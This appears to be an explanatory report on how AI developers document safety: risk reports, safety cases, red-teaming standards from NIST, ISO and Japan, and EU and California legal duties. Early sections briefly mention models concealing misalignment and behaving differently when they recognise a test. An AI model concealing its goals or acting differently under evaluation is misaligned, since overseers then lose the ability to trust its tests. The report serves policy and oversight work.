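The rating's wording has changed little over a year, but the qualifications around it have changed considerably. The pilot described the risk as "not fully negligible". In April, the summary table in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gave it as "Very low, but higher than for previous models". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August that most coverage of the new report had led with the change to "low".

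Anthropic's April table is a careful summary that includes the rating, the main safeguards, and the improvements the company hopes to make, such as wider internal monitoring. The phrase "higher than for previous models" is especially useful because it shows the direction of change when the category stays the same. But the table is too small to show how the claims depend on one another.

A system card may contain even less of the argument. The July card for Claude Opus 5, for example, relied on the "very low" rating of Claude Fable 5. By the middle of August, Anthropic had raised its overall rating for misalignment. The comparison between the two models could still be sound, but the standard behind it had changed. Anthropic gives its reasons in the August report, so anyone who relies on a later card, such as September's for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, should read that report alongside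 it.

The rating "low" leaves out Anthropic's view that the evidence probably supported "very low" and how much the rating depends on the models being bad at concealment. A card could fix much of this with one sentence naming the assumption most likely to change the rating if it proved wrong.

Risk reports also go out of date, and later ones can revise earlier judgments. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) puts the interval between Anthropic's reports at three to six months. In the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". The same section disclosed that filters against bioweapons help had not run on a large body of contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web. Anthropic therefore made its February judgment while the filters were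 not screening those chats.

### Safety cases

A safety case starts from the conclusion that a system is safe enough where people will use it, which its writers then have to establish. The 2024 paper *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

A developer that wants to release a chatbot to the public might make the top-level claim that the chatbot, with its filters on, gives an untrained person no significant help in making a biological weapon. It could support this claim with evidence from an uplift study that the model lacks the knowledge, or with evidence from red teaming that the filters reliably block it. The safety case would also list its assumptions, such as that nobody steals the model's parameters and runs it without filters. If someone did steal them, the developer could see at once which part of the argument had failed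 and whether the rest was enough to support the claim.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's report has much of the structure of a safety case, with numbered claims, supporting claims and evidence. The main difference is that a risk report can end with any rating and still be good, whereas a safety case that doesn't reach its conclusion gives the developer no grounds to proceed. A safety case therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it also gives the writers a reason to find arguments for an answer they have already chosen. Someone else needs to look for flaws in the argument, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did on behalf of the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

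Supporters see safety cases as useful both for companies' own decisions and for regulation. In *Safety Cases*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but they leave open several questions about how to write one.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A system card comes too late for this, because a model can cause trouble inside the company long before release.

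The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Including the investigations is a good choice, because an incident may be the clearest sign that part of a safety case's argument is wrong. But OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so the guidelines list what a safety case should contain and are far from a finished one. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Managing frontier AI risk*, arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

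In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want to rethink the foundations of AI safety cases, and criticise current versions for falling short of the discipline in other industries. OpenAI accepts that matching aviation or nuclear power will be hard, and attributes this to the complexity that emerges at each new level of ability. That explanation has some merit. An aircraft engineer can test a part until it breaks and expect the next one to behave in much the same way, but a new model may have abilities its predecessor lacked and may act differently because it recognises the test.

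Despite the complexity, developers could fix some weaknesses today without any advance in the science of testing. Anthropic wrote in August that it believed mitigating hidden flaws in code should be possible and that it would invest the necessary resources if required. Mowshowitz asks what would count as "required" and wants a commitment to act at a stated point. A developer could make that commitment now. It could also define its risk ratings, distinguish existing safeguards from planned ones, and name the events that would force it to reopen the case.

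The table compares the documents on content, purpose, detail and how long a reader can rely on them.

| Document | Content | Purpose | Level of detail | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended use, main results, limitations | To help people choose and use a model | A short summary | Until the model changes |
| System card | Safety tests, safeguards and deployment | To explain a release as a whole | Broad, often with little on each test | Until the model or its safeguards change |
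| Red-teaming report | Attacks, findings, fixes and retests | To get weaknesses fixed | Exact, with some details restricted | Until the system changes or new attacks appear |
| Evaluation report | Design, conditions and results of one test or set of tests | To let others check or repeat the work | Full method for a few results | Lasting for the version tested, but weaker evidence about later ones |
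| Risk report | Threats, claims, evidence, limitations and a rating | To judge the overall risk from a developer's models | Full reasoning, with individual tests in brief | About three to six months at Anthropic |
| Safety case | A safety claim with its argument, evidence and assumptions | To show that a system is safe enough in a stated setting | Each step from evidence to conclusion | Until the system, its setting or an assumption changes |

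## What do standards bodies ask developers to document?

Developers mostly decide for themselves what to record about their tests and what terms such as "low risk" mean. Standards bodies are trying to change that with guidance ranging from short suggestions to a 15-step procedure for a red-teaming exercise. The guidance is most detailed on how testers worked and weakest on who accepted the remaining risk. Nearly all of it is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft.

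### NIST's Generative AI Profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency that publishes technical guidance but doesn't regulate AI companies. Its work on red teaming grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) recounts that the order called for "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing" before public release.

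The best-known result is the Generative AI Profile, a companion volume in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It describes 12 risks, from false answers to help with weapons, and suggests actions for managing them. Each action has a code. Those that matter most for test records and approvals are scattered through the document:

- **Thresholds (GV-1.3-002):** set minimum criteria for performance or assurance, and review them when deciding whether to deploy.
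- **Retention (GV-1.5-003):** have a policy for keeping the history of tests and evaluations.
- **Gaps (MS-1.1-009):** document the risks that nobody can measure, and explain why.
- **Independence (MS-1.3-003):** verify that testers are "not directly involved in system development tasks for the same GAI model" (GAI means generative AI).
- **Reporting (MS-2.3-003):** share test results with the people who have authority to approve a release.
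- **Instructions (MS-2.8-002):** document what the developer told its red teamers and annotators to do.
- **Use of results (MS-4.2-005):** document how red teaming and other outside feedback affected the design and the "go/no-go" decision.
- **Trade-offs (MG-1.3-001):** document the decision process for risks that fall within the organisation's tolerance.

Together, these records would let an outsider reconstruct much of a release decision. The instructions are especially worth keeping. For example, a reader who didn't know that IMDA's testers wrote as ordinary users could mistake the results for a measure of resistance to attack.

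NIST doesn't combine its suggested actions into a single report, and it lets developers set the most important threshold, their own risk tolerance. A developer should reduce, transfer or avoid any risk beyond that tolerance, so a company with a high tolerance could accept a serious risk and still follow every suggestion. NIST also assumes that someone has the authority to approve a release, but it doesn't ask the developer to record who that person was.

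NIST's action MS-2.9-002 on model documentation lists proposed use, limitations, the quality and origin of data, architecture, training methods, evaluation data and ethical considerations, among other details. This resembles Mitchell and colleagues' list for the first model cards, but it leaves out the results. NIST covers measurement under other actions, so a developer who used only this list as a template could produce a card with no scores.

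A NIST appendix describes four types of red teaming, done by the general public, by experts, by both together, or by people working with AI. NIST advises developers to analyse the results further before managers act on them, and warns that current tests may not match the conditions in which people will use a product.

### The draft on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's later *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) comes much closer to a specification for a red-teaming report. It covers the deliberate use of powerful general-purpose models to cause harm, such as by making weapons or attacking computer systems, but not accidents. The institute was part of NIST and has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

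The draft has seven objectives, from anticipating misuse before training to disclosing how the developer manages it. Under each practice, the institute lists documents that would show whether the developer had followed it. For every red-teaming exercise, the developer should record:

- the risks that the exercise addressed
- the goal that the team received
- the team's composition and expertise
- its resources, level of access and time
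- how far it succeeded, and how the team itself interprets the outcome.

The team's own interpretation of the results is an unusual and valuable item. A developer might present a drop from 12 successful attacks to 3 in 200 attempts as proof that a new filter works, while the testers believe that another week would have produced many more.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends choosing red teamers who are independent of the developer and have no incentive against finding problems. But the only details about them in its documentation list are their composition and expertise, so a developer could complete the record without saying whether they were independent.

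Another recommendation is to compare the testers' time and resources with those of a real attacker, and to make the task easier if the attacker would have more. A developer whose testers have only two weeks might give them deeper access to the model or divide a long task into parts. This is sensible, but it changes what a successful attack shows, so the report should describe any help the testers had.

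Once safeguards are in place, the developer should document the assessed risk of each planned deployment and "the basis for determining that the risk of misuse was adequately managed". The institute suggests leaving a "margin of safety" because attackers may learn new methods after release, with a larger margin for severe or uncertain risks. A developer that followed this advice would have to explain its decision but would still not have to name the person who made it.

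Some of this material would go into public transparency reports, updated regularly, for instance with each major version. More sensitive details could go only to suitable recipients, such as national security authorities. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also asks developers to keep an internal summary of possible weaknesses in their evaluations and risk management, and of any errors they have found in their disclosures. An auditor would probably learn more from this summary than from the public report.

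The draft's status is uncertain. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute revised the first version after more than 70 experts commented on it. The second comment period ended in March 2025. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the draft as "processing consultation".

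### Drafts on benchmarks and evaluations

CAISI has since turned to benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft called AI 800-2, with comments due by 31 March 2026. The draft is meant to make results more valid, transparent and reproducible. Reuel and colleagues found many basic settings missing from published results, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew CAISI's attention to the researchers' own findings on the reliability of AI agents.

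A related publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST applied a generalised linear mixed model, which can allow for some questions being harder than others, to the scores of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this method measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques do. Developers could use it to produce the uncertainty intervals that their model cards often lack.

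In August 2026, NIST (2026) asked people who write evaluation reports and people who use them, such as procurement specialists, to comment on AI 200-2, a draft on designing evaluations. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), describes a four-stage method that lets an organisation build a test around its own needs. That should make evaluations more relevant to each user but could also make them harder to compare.

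### A template for public documentation

NIST addresses cards most directly in its Zero Drafts project, in which it writes a preliminary standard with public input and then gives it to the committees that develop international standards. Its September 2025 outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), already contained templates. NIST asked reviewers which parts a standard should require and how to include descriptions of testing. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) presented a full draft in July 2026.

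The draft has one template for datasets and another for models, which organisations can extend for particular uses. Amironesei and Dunietz advise developers to document their work continuously instead of leaving it until release. They also describe eight qualities of good documentation, including correctness, freshness and findability, and acknowledge that some conflict. For example, a more informative card is harder to keep up to date, and evaluation results that help a customer may also help an attacker.

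The draft's biggest limitation is that it covers a model's architecture and parameters but not the classifiers and other safeguards around it. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation of whole systems is less mature, and that NIST has found no principled way to include some components while leaving out others. It is reasonable to postpone this problem, but it matters a great deal for safety because results with and without filters can differ sharply, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed. A customer may therefore learn very little about the product from an accurate card for the model alone.

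The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, has pressed NIST on similar points. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group wanted a clearer definition of "robustness", which can mean resistance to attack or steady performance across test conditions. It also objected to NIST labelling governance "out of scope" in the draft the group reviewed. This is a good objection because a card without a governance section gives readers no obvious place to learn who approved a release.

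NIST took comments on the July draft until 16 September and said the next revision might be the last. The draft will then go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI standards. If SC 42 accepts the project, other countries can change the text, and Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST will be "just one voice among many". NIST has also outlined a second Zero Draft, on testing and evaluation.

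### ISO/IEC standards

SC 42 belongs to two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is their main standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It sets requirements for a *management system*, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to control its work.

The standard requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, record those assessments and its response, assign responsibilities and carry out internal audits. Top management must review the system at planned intervals. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating risks and accept the residual risk. This is a more direct requirement for sign-off than anything in NIST's guidance, but the organisation chooses the managers and decides how much risk they may accept. The standard doesn't prescribe a red-teaming exercise or the contents of a system card.

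The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing. Part 2, published in November 2025, explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2*, 2025).

Part 7 will cover red teaming. Its intended contents are definitions, risks, objectives, attack vectors, and methods for planning and running an exercise, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a listing from Serbia's standards institute. The project reached stage 20.00 on 15 April 2025, which means only that the subcommittee had registered it. In August 2026, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a listing from Germany's standards body, still showed it as an approved work item. Publication before 2027 therefore looks very unlikely, and developers cannot yet meaningfully claim to follow an ISO/IEC standard for AI red teaming.

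Part 8 concerns systems that generate text in response to prompts. Singapore proposed it, and SC 42 considered it at a meeting there in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). ISO lists red teaming, the interpretation of results and best practices for documentation among Part 8's subjects, so it may eventually be the most relevant part for anyone writing a report. A working group has prepared a draft, but Part 8 builds on Part 7, which is also unfinished.

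### Japan's 15 steps

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is the most complete procedure of the group. It is for companies that develop or provide systems based on language models. The Japan AI Safety Institute published the first version in September 2024, then revised it the following March after carrying out an exercise on a system that retrieves documents before it answers. The 15 steps fall into three phases:

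1. **Planning (steps 1–5).** Management decides whether to go ahead, using a proposal that covers the threats, purpose, team, schedule and cost. The team then defines the system under test, the points of access and how much testers will know in advance. It also confirms whom to alert if something goes wrong.
2. **Attacks (steps 6–10).** The team writes scenarios, tries attacks on individual prompts and then attacks the whole system. It keeps logs and screenshots, and finally asks staff to restore any defences they had relaxed for the test.
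3. **Reporting and repair (steps 11–15).** The team reports its results, the product's managers write a final report, and senior management approves an improvement plan. Later meetings review progress, with further red teaming if necessary.

The red team's report gives the date, preconditions, routes of attack and scenarios. For each successful attack, it includes the actual prompts and responses, the reason for counting it as a success, the likely risk and whether the system's operator noticed. Detection matters because an attack that triggers an alert within a minute may be much less serious than one that nobody sees.

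Records must be detailed enough for someone to repeat an attack after the fix. The Japan AI Safety Institute also warns that automated tools often report attacks as successful when they weren't, and advises experts to check the results by hand. If the team finds a serious and urgent weakness, it should tell the people concerned immediately instead of waiting for the report.

The final report adds the likelihood of an attack, the possible damage to the business and potential fixes. The managers responsible for developing and providing the product write this report. They also have to consider the release schedule, so they have some reason to play down the findings, and they present the report to the management team only "if necessary". Giving management the red team's own report as well would be safer.

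The red team also dissolves oddly early, after management approves the improvement plan but before anyone confirms that the improvements work. The guide recommends checking the improvements and repeating the red teaming if necessary, but the company may have to assemble a new team to do this.

Management approves only the improvement plan, so a company using the guide would need to add separate records of the decisions to accept the residual risk and permit release.

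### Singapore, OWASP and the Frontier Model Forum

Singapore has worked on guidance, exercises and international standards. IMDA's Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models covers common problems such as false answers, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also hosts a best-practice document on evaluations, written by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes. The document explicitly leaves out red teaming, the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't tell developers whether a score is good enough for release.

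OWASP, a software security non-profit, published its GenAI Red Teaming Guide in January 2025. The guide divides testing into four areas: the model, its implementation, the surrounding infrastructure and behaviour in use. This scope is much closer to the Japanese institute's view of a system than to NIST's template for a model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include several of the largest AI developers, has published short briefs on safety evaluations. One, on biological risks, proposes tiers of reporting so that developers can share sensitive details with fewer people. STREAM sets out what a report on a single chemical or biological test should contain.

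### How the demands compare

The next table compares the four documents that make the most specific demands about testing or approval.

| Item | NIST's Generative AI Profile | US draft on misuse | ISO/IEC 42001 | Japanese guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scope | Partly, through plans and testers' instructions | Yes, with the risk, goal and level of access | No specific demand for red teaming | Yes, with the system, environment and scenarios |
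| Tester independence | Yes, from development of the same model | Recommended, but not listed as a record | For internal auditors only | Recommended |
| Success criteria | For deployment, but not for a single attack | Recommended, with the level of success recorded | The organisation sets its own | Yes, with a reason for each success |
| Severity | No common scale | Likelihood and impact of each threat | Levels of risk, on the organisation's own scale | Likelihood and damage |
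| Fixes | Partly, including how many security recommendations staff carry out | Safeguards and evidence that they work | Treatment plan and corrective actions | Improvement plan and follow-up |
| Residual risk | Decisions on risks within tolerance | Yes, for each deployment | Yes, with formal acceptance | No separate acceptance |
| Named approver | No | No | A designated manager | Management, for the improvement plan |

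None of the four sets a common severity scale for findings, so one company's "high" may be another's "medium" even if both follow the same guidance. The gap over approval also matters, because a record of a decision is much less useful if nobody can tell who was responsible for it.

The documents conflict in several places, including on what makes a tester independent. NIST requires only that testers did not help develop the same model, so an employee from another team would qualify. The U.S. AI Safety Institute looks for independence from the developer, which an employee would probably lack. The Japanese guide allows either staff or outsiders, and lets the product's managers help decide the scope as long as the testers remain independent. A report that only calls its testers "independent" could mean any of these. A separate standard, AEF-1, deals specifically with outside evaluators.

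Standards bodies also differ over how much help testers should have. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes tests without inside knowledge as closest to an attacker's perspective, but recommends combining them with better-informed tests. The US draft favours giving testers extra help where real attackers have more time or skill than they do. Suppose a team with no inside knowledge fails in all 20 attempts, and a team that has seen the design of the filters succeeds in 5 out of 20. Both results can be correct, since they measure resistance to attackers with different levels of knowledge, but a developer that reports only the first will make its product look safer.

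Guidance also differs on publication. The Japanese institute wants strict security for red-teaming reports because attackers could exploit them, while the US draft calls for regular public reports. A public summary with a restricted annex would satisfy both.

The NIST template covers only the model, while the Japanese guide covers the whole system, and this conflict is the hardest to resolve. A developer that wants to follow both should keep model and system results separate and label each with the safeguards that were active.

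### What a certificate would attest

A company can hire a certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate means the auditors found that the company's management system met the standard, within a stated scope, at the time of the audit. It is useful evidence that the company has assigned responsibilities, keeps records and has a process for accepting risk.

The certificate does not show that any particular model is safe. Suppose a red team gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot in 12 of 200 attempts, and the responsible manager accepts the risk, records the reasons and approves the release. An auditor could find that the process met the standard even if a biosecurity expert thought the decision was reckless. The certificate also doesn't show whether the red team was competent, because the standard doesn't set a required skill level for red teams.

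A certificate's scope can also mislead buyers. It might cover the department that builds customer-service tools but not the one that trains the underlying model. A hospital choosing a chatbot should therefore ask which activities the certificate covers and still request the red-teaming results.

Amironesei and Dunietz explain that "shall" in NIST's draft documentation template marks only what a document needs before its publisher can validly claim to conform. As with STREAM, complete reporting would not improve a poor test.

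### Why most of the guidance is voluntary

NIST has no general power to make AI companies follow its guidance, and ISO and IEC develop standards that organisations choose to adopt. Legal duties have to come from legislation, a regulator or a contract. The documents also differ in how finished they are:

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | Generative AI Profile | Published July 2024 |
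| NIST AI 800-1 | Misuse risk | Second draft, January 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Benchmark evaluations | First draft; comments closed March 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmarks | Published February 2026 |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Public documentation | First draft; comments closed September 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Design of evaluations | First draft, August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Published December 2023 |
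| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Approved work item, August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Systems that generate text | Working draft |
| Japanese guide | Red teaming | Version 1.10, March 2025 |

There is a scientific reason for caution as well as a legal one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions. A law that required one particular test could oblige companies to keep using it after researchers had found it misleading. The institute instead lets developers choose other practices if they document why these work at least as well. The limited science justifies flexibility about testing methods, but it is a much weaker reason to leave basic records optional, since developers can already write down which version they tested, how long the testers had and who accepted the risk.

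International standards also take a long time to agree. Since SC 42 registered its red-teaming project in April 2025, OpenAI has released models from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2. A standard that described specific attacks would be out of date by the time it was published, so the committee has good reason to concentrate on planning, methods and records.

A hospital or government department can require a supplier, by contract, to provide the red-teaming record described in the US misuse draft, the evidence of fixes described in the Japanese guide, and the name of the manager who accepted the residual risk. Large buyers are in the best position to insist on this. A small company that buys access on a developer's standard terms usually has to rely on what the developer publishes.

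## What must developers publish, file or sign by law?

Some of the documentation that standards bodies recommend is now required by law. The European Union and California have rules in force for developers of the most capable models, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. China expects a safety assessment from many companies that offer generative AI to the public. US federal agencies request documents from companies that sell them language models.

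Regulators usually receive much more information than the public does, and few rules require a named person to sign. The clearest signature rule is in a Chinese technical document from 2024, but the national standard that followed in 2025 doesn't repeat the rule.

| Rules | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with an exemption for many open-source models | In force since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
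| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Same dates |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| China's generative AI standard | Public services, mainly those that could shape public opinion | In effect since 1 November 2025 |
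| US federal purchasing rules | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Memorandum issued in December 2025 |

The EU and California both use the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of a model's ability. According to *GPAI models*, an online guide to the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model carries *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules expected these duties to cover about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of those rules, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

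California's threshold is ten times higher and has the opposite weakness. A developer that trains a dangerous model with computation below it has no duties under the law. The EU is better protected against this because the European Commission can also treat a model as carrying systemic risk because of its abilities or its effect on the market.

### The EU's basic documentation

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, share part of it with companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act leaves many details open, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way.

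The Code's Model Documentation Form (European Commission, 2025) has boxes showing who may receive each answer. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, gets the most detail.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
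| Computation used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Reasons for key training choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes |

The answers on training data should be far more informative than the brief section in a typical system card. The form covers the number of data points, how they were collected, and the steps taken to find illegal or biased material. Regulators see these answers only on request, and the AI Office must specify the items it wants, state its legal basis and purpose, and show that it needs them for its work.

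The form has no field for test results or known limitations. A company building a hospital chatbot would learn which inputs the model accepts and what its licence allows, but would have to ask how often it gives dangerous advice. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the Code, commits developers to providing, on request, further information that such a company needs to understand the model's abilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The company needs to know what to ask for, which is easier for a large buyer with its own AI specialists.

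Developers must complete the documentation before they release the model in the EU, update it when the details change, and keep old versions for ten years after release. Investigators may later need an old version if the model has changed but kept the same name.

EU law exempts most free and open-source models unless they carry systemic risk. This spares small teams a lot of paperwork, but it also means the law will do little about the vague safety sections that Chae and colleagues found in the cards of open-weight models.

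### Adversarial testing and the Model Report

Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially and document the tests. The Future of Life Institute's copy of Annex XI, which lists what the Act requires in technical documentation, has separate entries for evaluation results and adversarial testing. The evaluation entry covers strategies, criteria, metrics and results, while the adversarial testing entry covers only the "measures put in place" for internal or external red teaming. A developer could try to satisfy the latter by describing its team and methods without reporting what the team found.

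Companies that follow the Code have less room to do this. They commit to giving the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before release, with all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, and the Code lists red teaming as a form of evaluation. The report combines elements of a system card, an evaluation report and a safety case:

- **The model:** its abilities and tendencies, how the developer trained it, its versions, its expected uses, and the principles and system prompt that guide its behaviour.
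- **Reasons for proceeding:** a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company made the decision.
- **Risks and tests:** scenarios, estimates of probability and severity, test methods, scores, elicitation and human baselines, plus at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
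- **Safeguards:** what the developer has done to prevent misuse and theft of the model, and the limitations of its safety measures.
- **Outside reports:** available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for having used no outside evaluator.
- **Next steps:** how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months, and any new safeguards it plans.

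The developer must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when fully elicited. This is useful because safeguards can hide a weakness, as SecureBio's tests found with the full safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

The random samples let the AI Office see what a test involved and whether the scoring looks reasonable, but five samples are too few to check a failure rate. If a model misbehaves in 3% of runs, the chance that five random samples include at least one failure is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. The AI Office can request a larger set, and should whenever a conclusion depends on failures being rare.

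#### Accepting the risk

Under the Code, a developer may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. For each, the developer sets measurable risk tiers based on the model's abilities, including at least one the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

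The developer still chooses its own tiers and decides what is acceptable, much as it sets its own risk tolerance under NIST's profile. The main difference is that it must defend those choices to a regulator. The most valuable requirement is probably the list of conditions that would undermine the justification. Anthropic's August risk report left open how its rating would change if a key assumption failed. A Model Report should show where its justification depends on such an assumption, and the developer must update the report if a listed condition occurs.

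Nobody has to sign the report by name. The Code defines a "confirmed" report as one that has received whatever approvals the company's own procedures require. It also suggests that a board committee oversee risk management, that executives such as the head of research manage the risks, and that another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitor them. The monitoring executive must not also run research or product development. The AI Office can therefore learn how the company made its decision, but not necessarily which person accepted the risk.

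#### Delivery and updates

A company should give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it immediately provides an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model. This is a sensible compromise because the AI Office can examine those reasons while the company finishes the technical detail.

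However, once the company has met its commitments, it can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report.

A developer must update the report if it has grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, a material improvement in the model or finding a flaw in an important test. If the reason is a deliberate change to a model on sale, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. Each update must include a log of what changed and why.

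Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. Under the Code, the first report is due within two days if the model's involvement led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, so poor monitoring can delay a report without causing the company to miss the deadline. Companies have 60 days after resolving an incident to file a final report with a root cause analysis.

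### Who has signed the Code, and what breaking the rules costs

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and the list included no major Chinese developer. The list had become slightly shorter since August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories.

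Companies that haven't signed the Code must demonstrate compliance in another way. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable for them and gives them a reason to accept commitments more specific than the Act's.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

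Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the rules deliberately or negligently, and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

### California's transparency report

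California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on frontier AI safety and a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

California's SB 53 emphasizes public documents more than the EU's rules do. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. This applies to smaller companies too, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. The transparency report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use.

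Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of third-party evaluators and other steps they took under their frontier safety framework. They may include these summaries in a system card or model card. The law therefore requires some of the content that developers previously included in these cards voluntarily. The law firm ZwillGen advises that existing cards may need more detail to comply.

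"Catastrophic risk" here covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A large developer could therefore comply without publishing anything on biased answers or on how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user. The law also doesn't require a minimum amount of red teaming or any particular evaluation.

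Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, review it every year and follow it. The framework should explain, among other things, how they set thresholds, use outside evaluators, and review the evidence when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

#### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. As with the restricted annex to a red-teaming report, readers at least know that something is missing. However, the law doesn't require an independent person to check whether the reason is genuine.

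The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they have followed their own frameworks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed the ban to exclude statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

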